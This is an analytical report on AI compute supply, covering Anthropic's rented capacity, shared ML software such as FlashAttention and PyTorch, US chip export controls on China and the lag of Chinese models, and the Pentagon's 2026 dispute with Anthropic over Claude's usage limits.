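| Date | Anthropic's capacity, with Colossus 1 | Share lost without Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, if it had already had Colossus 1 | 1.7 gigawatts | 18% |
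| Mid-2026, after known growth at Amazon's Project Rainier | About 2 gigawatts | 15% |
| End of 2027, by OpenAI's forecast | 7 to 8 gigawatts | About 4% |

OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was trying to show investors that Anthropic was short of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, which would put the share in the first row between 14% and 23%. The mid-2026 figure leaves out new capacity from other suppliers, so the true share was probably somewhat lower.

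Losing all the SpaceX leases would be much worse for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. SpaceX received almost the same amount from its largest customer that quarter, so nearly all of Anthropic's short-term spending may have gone to SpaceX. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip as the rest, it would have been about a third of Anthropic's total capacity.

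If Anthropic lost Colossus 1, it could protect its customers at first by moving chips away from research. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Rainier's growth and Colossus 1 add up to 1.67 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic had that many in mid-2026 and used half of them for research and training, taking every replacement chip from that half would cut its research capacity by a third. Customers might notice nothing for months, but Anthropic's next model could be late.

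xAI built the first phase of Colossus exceptionally fast, and even that took more than ninety days, so Anthropic would have to rent capacity that already existed. It could probably find some during a surplus like the one in late 2026. But Musk said he might want the chips back when computing was very scarce, which is when Anthropic would have the most trouble replacing them.

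## Shared software: CUDA, PyTorch, JAX and Triton

A developer can use rented chips only if its software runs on them. Anthropic could fill SpaceX's data centre with work partly because it already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs elsewhere. Much of the software it needed is free, and competing developers use the same packages and help write them.

Free software easily meets most of the conditions for equal supply, because anyone can download it and one developer's copy doesn't leave less for others. But developers can still get improvements at different times, and engineers who know how to make the software run fast are scarce.

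### From a line of code to the chip

The best example is attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word in a text to the others. For every token (a word or part of one), the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and attention computes

output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

where d is the length of each query. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values.

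A researcher can write attention in a few lines of PyTorch, but a GPU that runs those lines as written spends much of its time waiting for data. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million attention scores, which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each. Q, K, V and the output together need only about 8 megabytes if d is 128. The GPU has to write all the scores to memory and read them back, and a large model does this many times in every layer.

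FlashAttention, a kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, computes attention in tiles small enough to fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory. This complicates softmax, which divides by a sum over the whole row, because each tile covers only part of the row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales its earlier results when it finds a higher score.

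Suppose a row has two scores, 1 and 3, for tokens with values of 10 and 20. After the first token, the maximum is 1, the sum is 1 and the unfinished output is 10. The second token raises the maximum to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and output by e^(1−3), or about 0.135, then adds 1 to the sum and 20 to the output. Dividing the new output, 21.35, by the new sum, 1.135, gives 18.8, the same answer as the full calculation.

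A researcher who wants a variation on attention in PyTorch can use a feature called FlexAttention. On an Nvidia GPU, the code passes through four stages:

1. The researcher writes a short Python function that changes the scores, for example to ignore distant words.
2. PyTorch's compiler records the operations, and its code generator, TorchInductor, merges them into a kernel written in Triton.
3. Triton, a language for writing kernels tile by tile, compiles the kernel into PTX, Nvidia's intermediate instruction format.
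4. Nvidia's own software turns the PTX into instructions for that model of GPU and runs them.

On a TPU, JAX instead records the operations and passes them to XLA, a compiler that merges them, plans memory use and splits the work across chips. XLA does not reliably find FlashAttention's method, so programmers write that kernel in Pallas, a part of JAX for writing kernels. A developer that moves from GPUs to TPUs can keep much of its Python but has to replace nearly all the software beneath it.

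### Who controls each layer

| Software | Who controls it | License | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, including the cuDNN library of ready-made kernels | Nvidia | Mostly proprietary, free to download | Nvidia GPUs only |
| Triton | Begun at Harvard and developed at OpenAI, with many outside contributors | MIT, open source | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and some other chips |
| PyTorch, including TorchInductor | PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation | BSD-style, open source | Most accelerators, best on Nvidia's |
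| JAX | Google | Apache 2.0, open source | TPUs, GPUs and some other chips |
| XLA | An open project that Google leads | Apache 2.0, though Google has kept the code for its TPUs closed | TPUs, GPUs and some other chips |
| FlashAttention | Dao and his collaborators | BSD, open source | Mainly Nvidia GPUs |

Meta began PyTorch in 2016 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2022. *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, cites estimates that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. That figure counts all applications equally, whether they are student projects or products like Gemini.

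Frontier developers are more evenly divided between PyTorch and JAX. Meta and OpenAI use PyTorch. Google trains Gemini with JAX, and xAI used JAX for its first Grok model. Anthropic relies heavily on its own code. According to SemiAnalysis, it writes all its own kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips and uses its own software to serve models on them.

xAI's choice shows how much a newcomer gains from shared tools. It released Grok 1 eight months after it was founded, using a framework that Google had spent years testing on its own models. Researchers it hired from Google DeepMind already knew how to use it.

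Sharing software also helps small developers more than large ones, because writing it costs about the same whatever the developer's size. A software team that costs $50 million a year would take half of a $100 million computing budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion one.

### How FlashAttention spread

FlashAttention has gone through four versions, and PyTorch has taken them up at very different speeds.

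| Version | Paper | Main target | Published speedup | Arrival in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 2 to 3 times standard PyTorch attention | March 2023 |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | About 2 times version 1 | January 2024 |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | 1.5 to 2 times version 2 | At first only as a separate package |
| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | Up to 1.3 times cuDNN 9.13, or 2.7 times Triton | Same day, through FlexAttention |

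*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives the speedup for version 1, and a DigitalOcean tutorial gives those for versions 2 and 3. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) reported the last row in *FlashAttention-4*. They came from six organizations, including Meta, Nvidia, Princeton and the cloud company Together AI, so companies that compete in other ways jointly wrote a kernel and released it for free.

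The delay before PyTorch users got a new version of FlashAttention shrank from ten months to none. On the day the version 4 paper came out, PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* announced that FlexAttention could use the new kernel, and reported that this made demanding workloads 1.2 to 3.2 times faster than FlexAttention's Triton version. Over 1,000 software projects had already adopted FlexAttention, according to a talk at the PyTorch Conference (2026). Their users could get most of the gain without writing a kernel.

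The work continued in public in September, when *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) described a kernel from Meta and the research company Colfax that was on average 7.3% faster than version 4 in 24 test cases. It was 1.5% slower at the forward pass of causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Most language models use causal attention, so Meta's gain in practice depends on its mix of training and serving.

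Sharing a faster kernel prevents one lab from keeping the speedup to itself, but it does not make up for differences in how many chips labs have.

That private advantage would be smaller than the published speedups suggest. If attention takes a fifth of a training run and becomes twice as fast, the run gets 10% shorter. Llama 3.1 405B's 67-day training run would take about 60 days, so keeping the kernel secret would gain a lab about a week on each run of that length. A lab that collected a dozen such improvements and published none of them could gain much more.

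Developers with old chips benefit less from shared kernels. *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out that FlashAttention's gains depend on particular hardware, and that some of the gains from version 3 are unavailable on the A100 and earlier GPUs. Developers waiting for newer Nvidia chips therefore also miss some of the gains from new software.

### What the largest developers keep to themselves

Developers with their own kernel programmers don't have to wait for the best public kernels, which usually come out long after the GPUs they run on. Nvidia was shipping the H100 in volume by early 2023, but Dao and his colleagues did not publish FlashAttention-3 until July 2024. Until then, public users had FlashAttention-2, which reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. The FlashAttention-4 paper likewise appeared more than a year after Nvidia began shipping the Blackwell GPUs it covers,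 though some of the code was public earlier.

Patel suggested to Huang that the large cloud companies have to write their own kernels to get the "last 5%" of performance. He added that OpenAI has its own replacements for Nvidia's standard libraries for matrix arithmetic and communication between GPUs. The advantage can be much larger than 5% for a developer that wants to try something new. According to the PyTorch Conference talk, FlexAttention had reached only about 60% of version 3's speed on H100-generation GPUs. Colfax Research reported that the new kernel raised this to 95% for the forward pass.

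A new kind of attention that doesn't fit an existing kernel runs slowly or exhausts the GPU's memory, however good the idea is. *FlexAttention*, the PyTorch post that introduced the feature, calls this a "software lottery". Shared software therefore pushes developers with few programmers toward designs that already have fast kernels. This helps keep their models alike, but it gives a lab that can write its own kernels a better chance of finding a design the others have missed.

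The software that manages a whole training run may matter more than any kernel. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, many of them from faulty hardware. It still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time, which implies an average loss of less than 17 minutes per interruption. A developer that lost an hour each time would have lost 19 days. Free training systems exist, including Nvidia's Megatron and PyTorch's TorchTitan, but the largest developers use their own systems, adapted to their data centres, and mostly keep them private.

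### Nvidia's engineers at the labs

Nvidia also sends engineers to help developers. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers it has assigned to AI labs "is insane", because nobody knows Nvidia's chips better than Nvidia does. He said these engineers can often easily get "another 2x" out of a lab's software, and that their work on a single kernel or the whole stack has made models run 1.5, 2 or 3 times as fast.

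If this is right, the help can be worth as much as a large delivery of chips. A lab that rents 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each pays about $1.75 billion a year. Doubling the speed of its software is worth as much as renting another 100,000, and it requires no additional wafers, memory or electricity.

Huang has an interest in making the help sound valuable, and a lab that has already tuned its software cannot gain that much. *FlashAttention-4* reports that its kernel reaches 71% of the B200's peak speed, so even a perfect kernel would be only 1.4 times as fast. The doublings must come from parts of a lab's software that its own staff have neglected, or from new chips they have not yet learned to use.

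Nvidia could quietly favor one lab through such engineering help. It can sell labs that use PyTorch the same GPUs at the same price and still send its best engineers to one of them. These engineers are scarce, Nvidia publishes no queue for them, and outsiders would see only that the lab had become more efficient. Besanson's reasoning about quality of service applies better to this help than to the chips, because nobody can inspect what help each customer received.

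No public evidence shows that Nvidia has done this. It probably gives more help to labs that buy more of its chips, which would benefit OpenAI more than Anthropic. Huang described OpenAI's computing as "vastly Nvidia" and said the two companies would still do a lot of work together. An engineer's time is also worth more at a lab with more GPUs, so Nvidia could help larger buyers more without favoring any lab.

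Some of what Nvidia's engineers know reaches everyone. One of them helped write version 4 of FlashAttention, and Huang said Nvidia contributes "enormously" to Triton. According to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*, Nvidia has since put several of version 4's techniques into its own cuDNN library, which any Nvidia customer can use. A lab gets a lasting advantage only from changes that suit its own models or that Nvidia agrees to keep confidential.

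### The cost of leaving Nvidia

CUDA makes it expensive to switch to another company's chips, even when those chips are cheaper. Suppose another accelerator costs 60% as much per hour as an Nvidia GPU and does 70% as much work. The same job then costs

0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86

or 86% of what it costs on Nvidia's chips. The developer saves 14%, but first it has to port its software, which means rewriting and testing it for the new chip. If porting costs $50 million, the result depends almost entirely on the developer's size:

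| Yearly spending on Nvidia GPUs | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost of porting |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $143 million | 4 months |
| $100 million | $14 million | 3½ years |
| $10 million | $1.4 million | 35 years |

A large developer can therefore avoid Nvidia's prices when a small one cannot. But the saving disappears if imperfect porting cuts the new chip's output from 70% of the GPU's to 60%. It also disappears if Nvidia's engineers make the developer's existing software 20% faster, because the new chip then does only 58% as much work as the GPU and the job costs 103% as much. So Nvidia can keep a customer by sending engineers, without cutting its price.

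Patel argued that a competing chip doesn't have to be better than Nvidia's, since Nvidia takes a margin of around 70%. Huang replied that companies that design custom chips for others take 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?" At those margins, a chip that costs $30 to make would sell for $100 from Nvidia and about $86 from a custom designer, a saving of 14%. But the custom designer's margin applies only to its own part of the work, and Huang didn't give a breakdown. Google and Anthropic, which have seen the actual prices, have bought custom chips in very large quantities.

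### Making chips interchangeable

Google has tried to get PyTorch running on TPUs since 2020. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) explains why its first attempt, PyTorch/XLA, fell short. Developers had to change their code to mark the parts to compile, compiling took very long, and the software could not run operations one at a time, as PyTorch users normally do when debugging. It was also slow to support PyTorch's new features.

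In mid-2025 Google began again, this time with Meta's PyTorch team, and on October 20, 2026 it released TorchTPU as open source. Moving a model from GPUs to TPUs can now be as simple as replacing "cuda" with "tpu" in one line. Google and Meta checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran without further changes. Simpson says the one-line change doesn't give a TPU's full speed, because a model's dimensions and operations may suit GPUs better.

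智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) relays Google's results from training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood TPUs. Google reached up to 52% of the chips' peak speed with a model of 8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run reached about 40% on H100s, but that model was fifty times larger and harder to spread over many chips. TorchTPU looks good enough for most companies, but it has not been shown to match Google's own JAX software on a frontier model.

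Amazon had released a similar tool, TorchNeuron, a day earlier. It runs PyTorch code on Trainium after one configuration change, according to Reuters' *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language* (2026). Bishop (2026), in *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool*, described it as an open-source test version available to all developers. Сизов reported that Amazon is also submitting changes to PyTorch itself so that features originally written for Nvidia's chips no longer depend on them.

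These tools matter most to small developers. If they cut the cost of porting from $50 million to $1 million, the developer that spends $10 million a year would recover that cost in about eight months instead of 35 years. A frontier developer gains less because it already has people who can port its software, and it still needs special kernels to reach full speed.

AI may soon write many of those kernels. Patel argued that the task suits AI because a program can check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. *AVO* (2026) used AI agents to search for better attention kernels for Blackwell, where further gains require expert knowledge and much repetitive testing. Google offers agents that help developers move programs to TPUs and fix errors during the move. Huang said Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to create its kernels.

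If any developer can rent a model that writes good kernels, kernels will become another shared input, and CUDA will protect Nvidia less. But the best kernel-writing model may belong to a lab that has not released it. That lab could use the model to speed up its own chips and train its next model sooner, the kind of feedback loop Yudkowsky expected to favor a leader.

Anthropic has gone furthest in using different chips side by side. According to Forlini, it told investors that its software for assigning jobs to these chips also lowers its costs. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) describes the strategy as a threat to Nvidia's prices. A customer has a much better bargaining position if it can move its work to other chips within days rather than a year.

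The flexibility of using several kinds of chip also adds complexity. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a hidden bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025). Anthropic explained that each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, though it holds all of them to strict standards of equivalence. Willison (2025) wrote that he had not appreciated how much complexity the mixture of chips added. A developer that used only one kind of chip would have fewer places to look for such a fault, but it would have no other kind to run its model on.

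### Whether an owner could withhold updates

Triton, PyTorch and JAX have open licenses (MIT, BSD and Apache, respectively) that let anyone use, change and pass on the code, which makes it almost impossible to refuse the software to one developer. OpenAI cannot stop Anthropic from using Triton, and Google could not stop xAI from building Grok on JAX. An owner that wanted to exclude one developer would have to stop publishing for everyone, and others could continue from the last public version. PyTorch is the safest in this respect because no single company owns it and many companies employ people who could maintain a copy.

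But these licenses don't require an owner to publish its next improvement promptly, or at all. Google can use a better version of XLA on Gemini for months before anyone else sees it. It can also give a new tool to chosen customers first. When Google released TorchTPU to the public, some of Google Cloud's largest customers were already using it in production.

The closed-source parts leave developers more exposed to their suppliers. Only Google can repair or improve the software that turns XLA's output into TPU instructions, so developers who have a problem with it must wait for Google. Nvidia's CUDA license lets the company withdraw the software from customers who break the terms, or from a whole country. The license also forbids customers to translate the output of CUDA's tools for use on other companies' chips.

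Refusing CUDA to a single American lab would be a clumsy way to harm it, because anyone can download the software from Nvidia and the lab's cloud suppliers have their own copies. A lab that lost access could keep running its existing GPUs on the old version, but it could not use the next generation of GPUs, which needs a newer version. Nvidia could do similar harm less visibly by giving another lab new versions of CUDA and help from its best engineers a few months earlier.

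## Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia and TSMC

Every American frontier developer can buy from Nvidia or from rivals whose chips TSMC also makes, so comparing these developers doesn't show how far one would fall behind without those suppliers. China is the closest thing to a test. The United States has restricted what Nvidia and TSMC may sell there, but Chinese developers still have PyTorch, Triton and published research. If sharing chip suppliers keeps developers at a similar level, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the restrictions tightened.

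### From the Huawei ban to the H200

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began requiring any foundry that used American equipment to get a license before making Huawei's chips. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries to the company that September. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced process is expensive and yields few working chips.

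The department extended the restrictions to the whole country in October 2022, when it barred sales of chips above certain performance limits, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A new rule barred H800 sales a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory. The department halted H20 sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision within three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 the Trump administration also agreed to allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's.

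In January 2026 Beijing itself ordered a block on H200 imports, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, and in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any to China. Meanwhile Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, was pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

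In November a House committee released records of licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped." The records end in May, as Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) noted, so nobody outside the companies and the two governments knows how many of the chips have arrived since.

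### What still got through

Huawei kept using chips made by TSMC for years after the ban. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Intermediaries had ordered the dies, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory.

Smugglers supplied other developers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally through the end of 2025, about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. It reached this figure from two directions:

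- For chips leaving legitimate channels, it added up indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected, and got about 530,000.
- For chips on sale inside China, it multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold, and got about 700,000.

Averaging the two simulations gives 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI guessed the share of smuggling that gets detected, putting it at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

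Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally permit. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is more than four times China's own stock, though Chinese companies must compete with other customers for them. Even the H200 licenses may add more capacity abroad than in China. ByteDance and Tencent are each allowed up to 100,000 chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

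### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling, and each of the top American cloud companies had a larger one. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points, and capacity rented abroad. A newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and Chinese production, is similar. Epoch AI found that since 2022 about 10% of AI computing power had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

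The gap between individual sites is even larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. xAI had more than that running at Colossus 1 in Memphis in September 2024. Horinger also needs roughly twice as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 1.

The restrictions probably explain much of this difference. The think tank IFP forecast that if all US chip exports to China were banned in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell GPU, the ratio would fall below four.

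### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the lag between Chinese and American models depend on the tests used. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a similar method with some private tests. Britain's AI Security Institute compares models on hacking tasks, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes its results.

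| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| British institute, July 2026, from Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

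CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ_i, each task *j* has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

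On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro came out only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and the gap was widest on those that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics competition problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

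Chinese developers are therefore closest in competition mathematics. In July 2026 AFP reported that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, had each scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Huawei has faced restrictions for longer than any other Chinese AI company, so its result is good evidence that the restrictions did not prevent it from developing a system with excellent mathematical reasoning. But six problems with definite answers or proofs are a narrow test, and a company can do well on them with far less computing power than it needs to serve millions of customers.

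The same month, Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers found that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

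Later reports disagree too. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. But a small difference in scores can hide a long lag. V4 Pro, for example, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on that mathematics test. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months. Together, the measurements put the lag at four to eight months for most of 2026, with no clear sign that it was growing.

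### Training with less computing power

Chinese developers have reached these scores with small training runs. Epoch AI estimates the number of operations behind several models of 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
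| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

By these figures, OpenAI used about sixteen times as many operations for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and xAI used over a hundred times as many for Grok 4. Epoch AI labels the two American figures speculative, so the true ratios could be quite different.

Much of the saving comes from a design known as a mixture of experts. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but it uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens:

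6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek activates only some of its model's parameters at a time during training. Activating all of them would take almost eleven times as many operations. DeepSeek also calculates with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. American developers can use both methods, so neither gives Chinese developers a lasting advantage.

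### Huawei's accelerators

Chinese developers also use more Chinese chips. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI accelerators sold in the country, about half of them from Huawei, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia still had 55% of the market, compared with the 95% it claimed before the restrictions.

Huawei's output is small when adjusted for chip speed. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If most of the 879,000 licensed American chips are as fast as the H200, they could add roughly as much computing power as Huawei's output.

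Memory limits Huawei more than processors do. Chinese companies make little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so far, and Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. A model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, which requires fetching its parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 with cheap, slower memory for the first stage and saves its HBM for another version that handles the second.

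About a third of Huawei's 2026 production depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out during the year. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it could also smuggle in ten times as much memory as China could make, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's software further reduces the performance developers get from its chips. CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, is much less mature, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, and otherwise to accept the extra cost of Chinese ones.

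DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of V4's training, according to a Reuters report cited in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, but Huawei did not specify which part. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That is roughly equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100s, fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

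### Why the lag is only months

China's lag is much shorter than its share of computing power would suggest. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of E each year, and the leader has R times as much as the follower. If both know the same methods, the follower trails by

lag in months = 12 × log R ÷ log E

With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the follower would be 25 months behind if E were 3, and still 15 months behind if E were 6. At E = 3, the formula gives the average measured lag of seven months for a developer with about half of the leader's computing power.

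One reading is that having the same chips matters less than the shared-supplier explanation implies. OpenAI led its American competitors by almost a year after GPT-4, although all of them could buy Nvidia's chips or use good substitutes. Chinese developers have since trailed the leaders by less than that on average, even though their access to chips has been restricted.

The restrictions have never cut China off completely. Chinese developers could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 for about a year after that, and smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Developers could also rent more chips abroad. Comparing national totals overstates their disadvantage, because no single American developer has 72% of the world's chips. China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents are about three times what xAI had at the end of 2025. One Chinese developer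 could probably match an American training run if it got enough of these chips, but they would have to come from many owners.

The effect may also be delayed. Chips last for years, so developers can keep training on what they bought before a rule changed. Huawei is only now running out of foreign parts, and China's share of computing power is still falling. If this delay is the main reason the lag is short, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, unless large numbers of H200s arrive first.

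Chinese developers may have made up for a shortage of chips by drawing on others' work. They can read American research, and The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. This would shorten their lag, but chips would remain just as important to the leading developers.

A comparison of released models can also miss part of the gap. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. A chip shortage can hurt a developer's business before it affects test scores. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, and gave up revenue that could have paid for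 its next model.

Some of the lag might exist even without restrictions. Brookings notes that Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, about a quarter of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, so there is also no good measure of the lag before the controls. Since January 2026, Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to license.

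The Chinese record therefore counts against the strongest form of the shared-supplier explanation, that a developer without equal access to the best chips would soon stop being competitive. It is weaker evidence against the claim that equal access narrows leads by some months, because Chinese developers got around some of the restrictions and found partial substitutes for what they lost. The evidence also comes from developers that were behind and could copy methods others had already proved, which a leader cut off from its suppliers could not do.

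## The Pentagon's order to stop doing business with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. Like export rules, which keep chips from a whole country, the order could have kept chips from Anthropic, which rented nearly all its computing from companies that sell to the military. None of those companies is known to have cut it off.

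### The dispute over Claude's limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably on its own, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

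Hegseth objected to a company holding a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. AFPI, a think tank allied with President Trump, made the government's case more generally, arguing that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business but cannot become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

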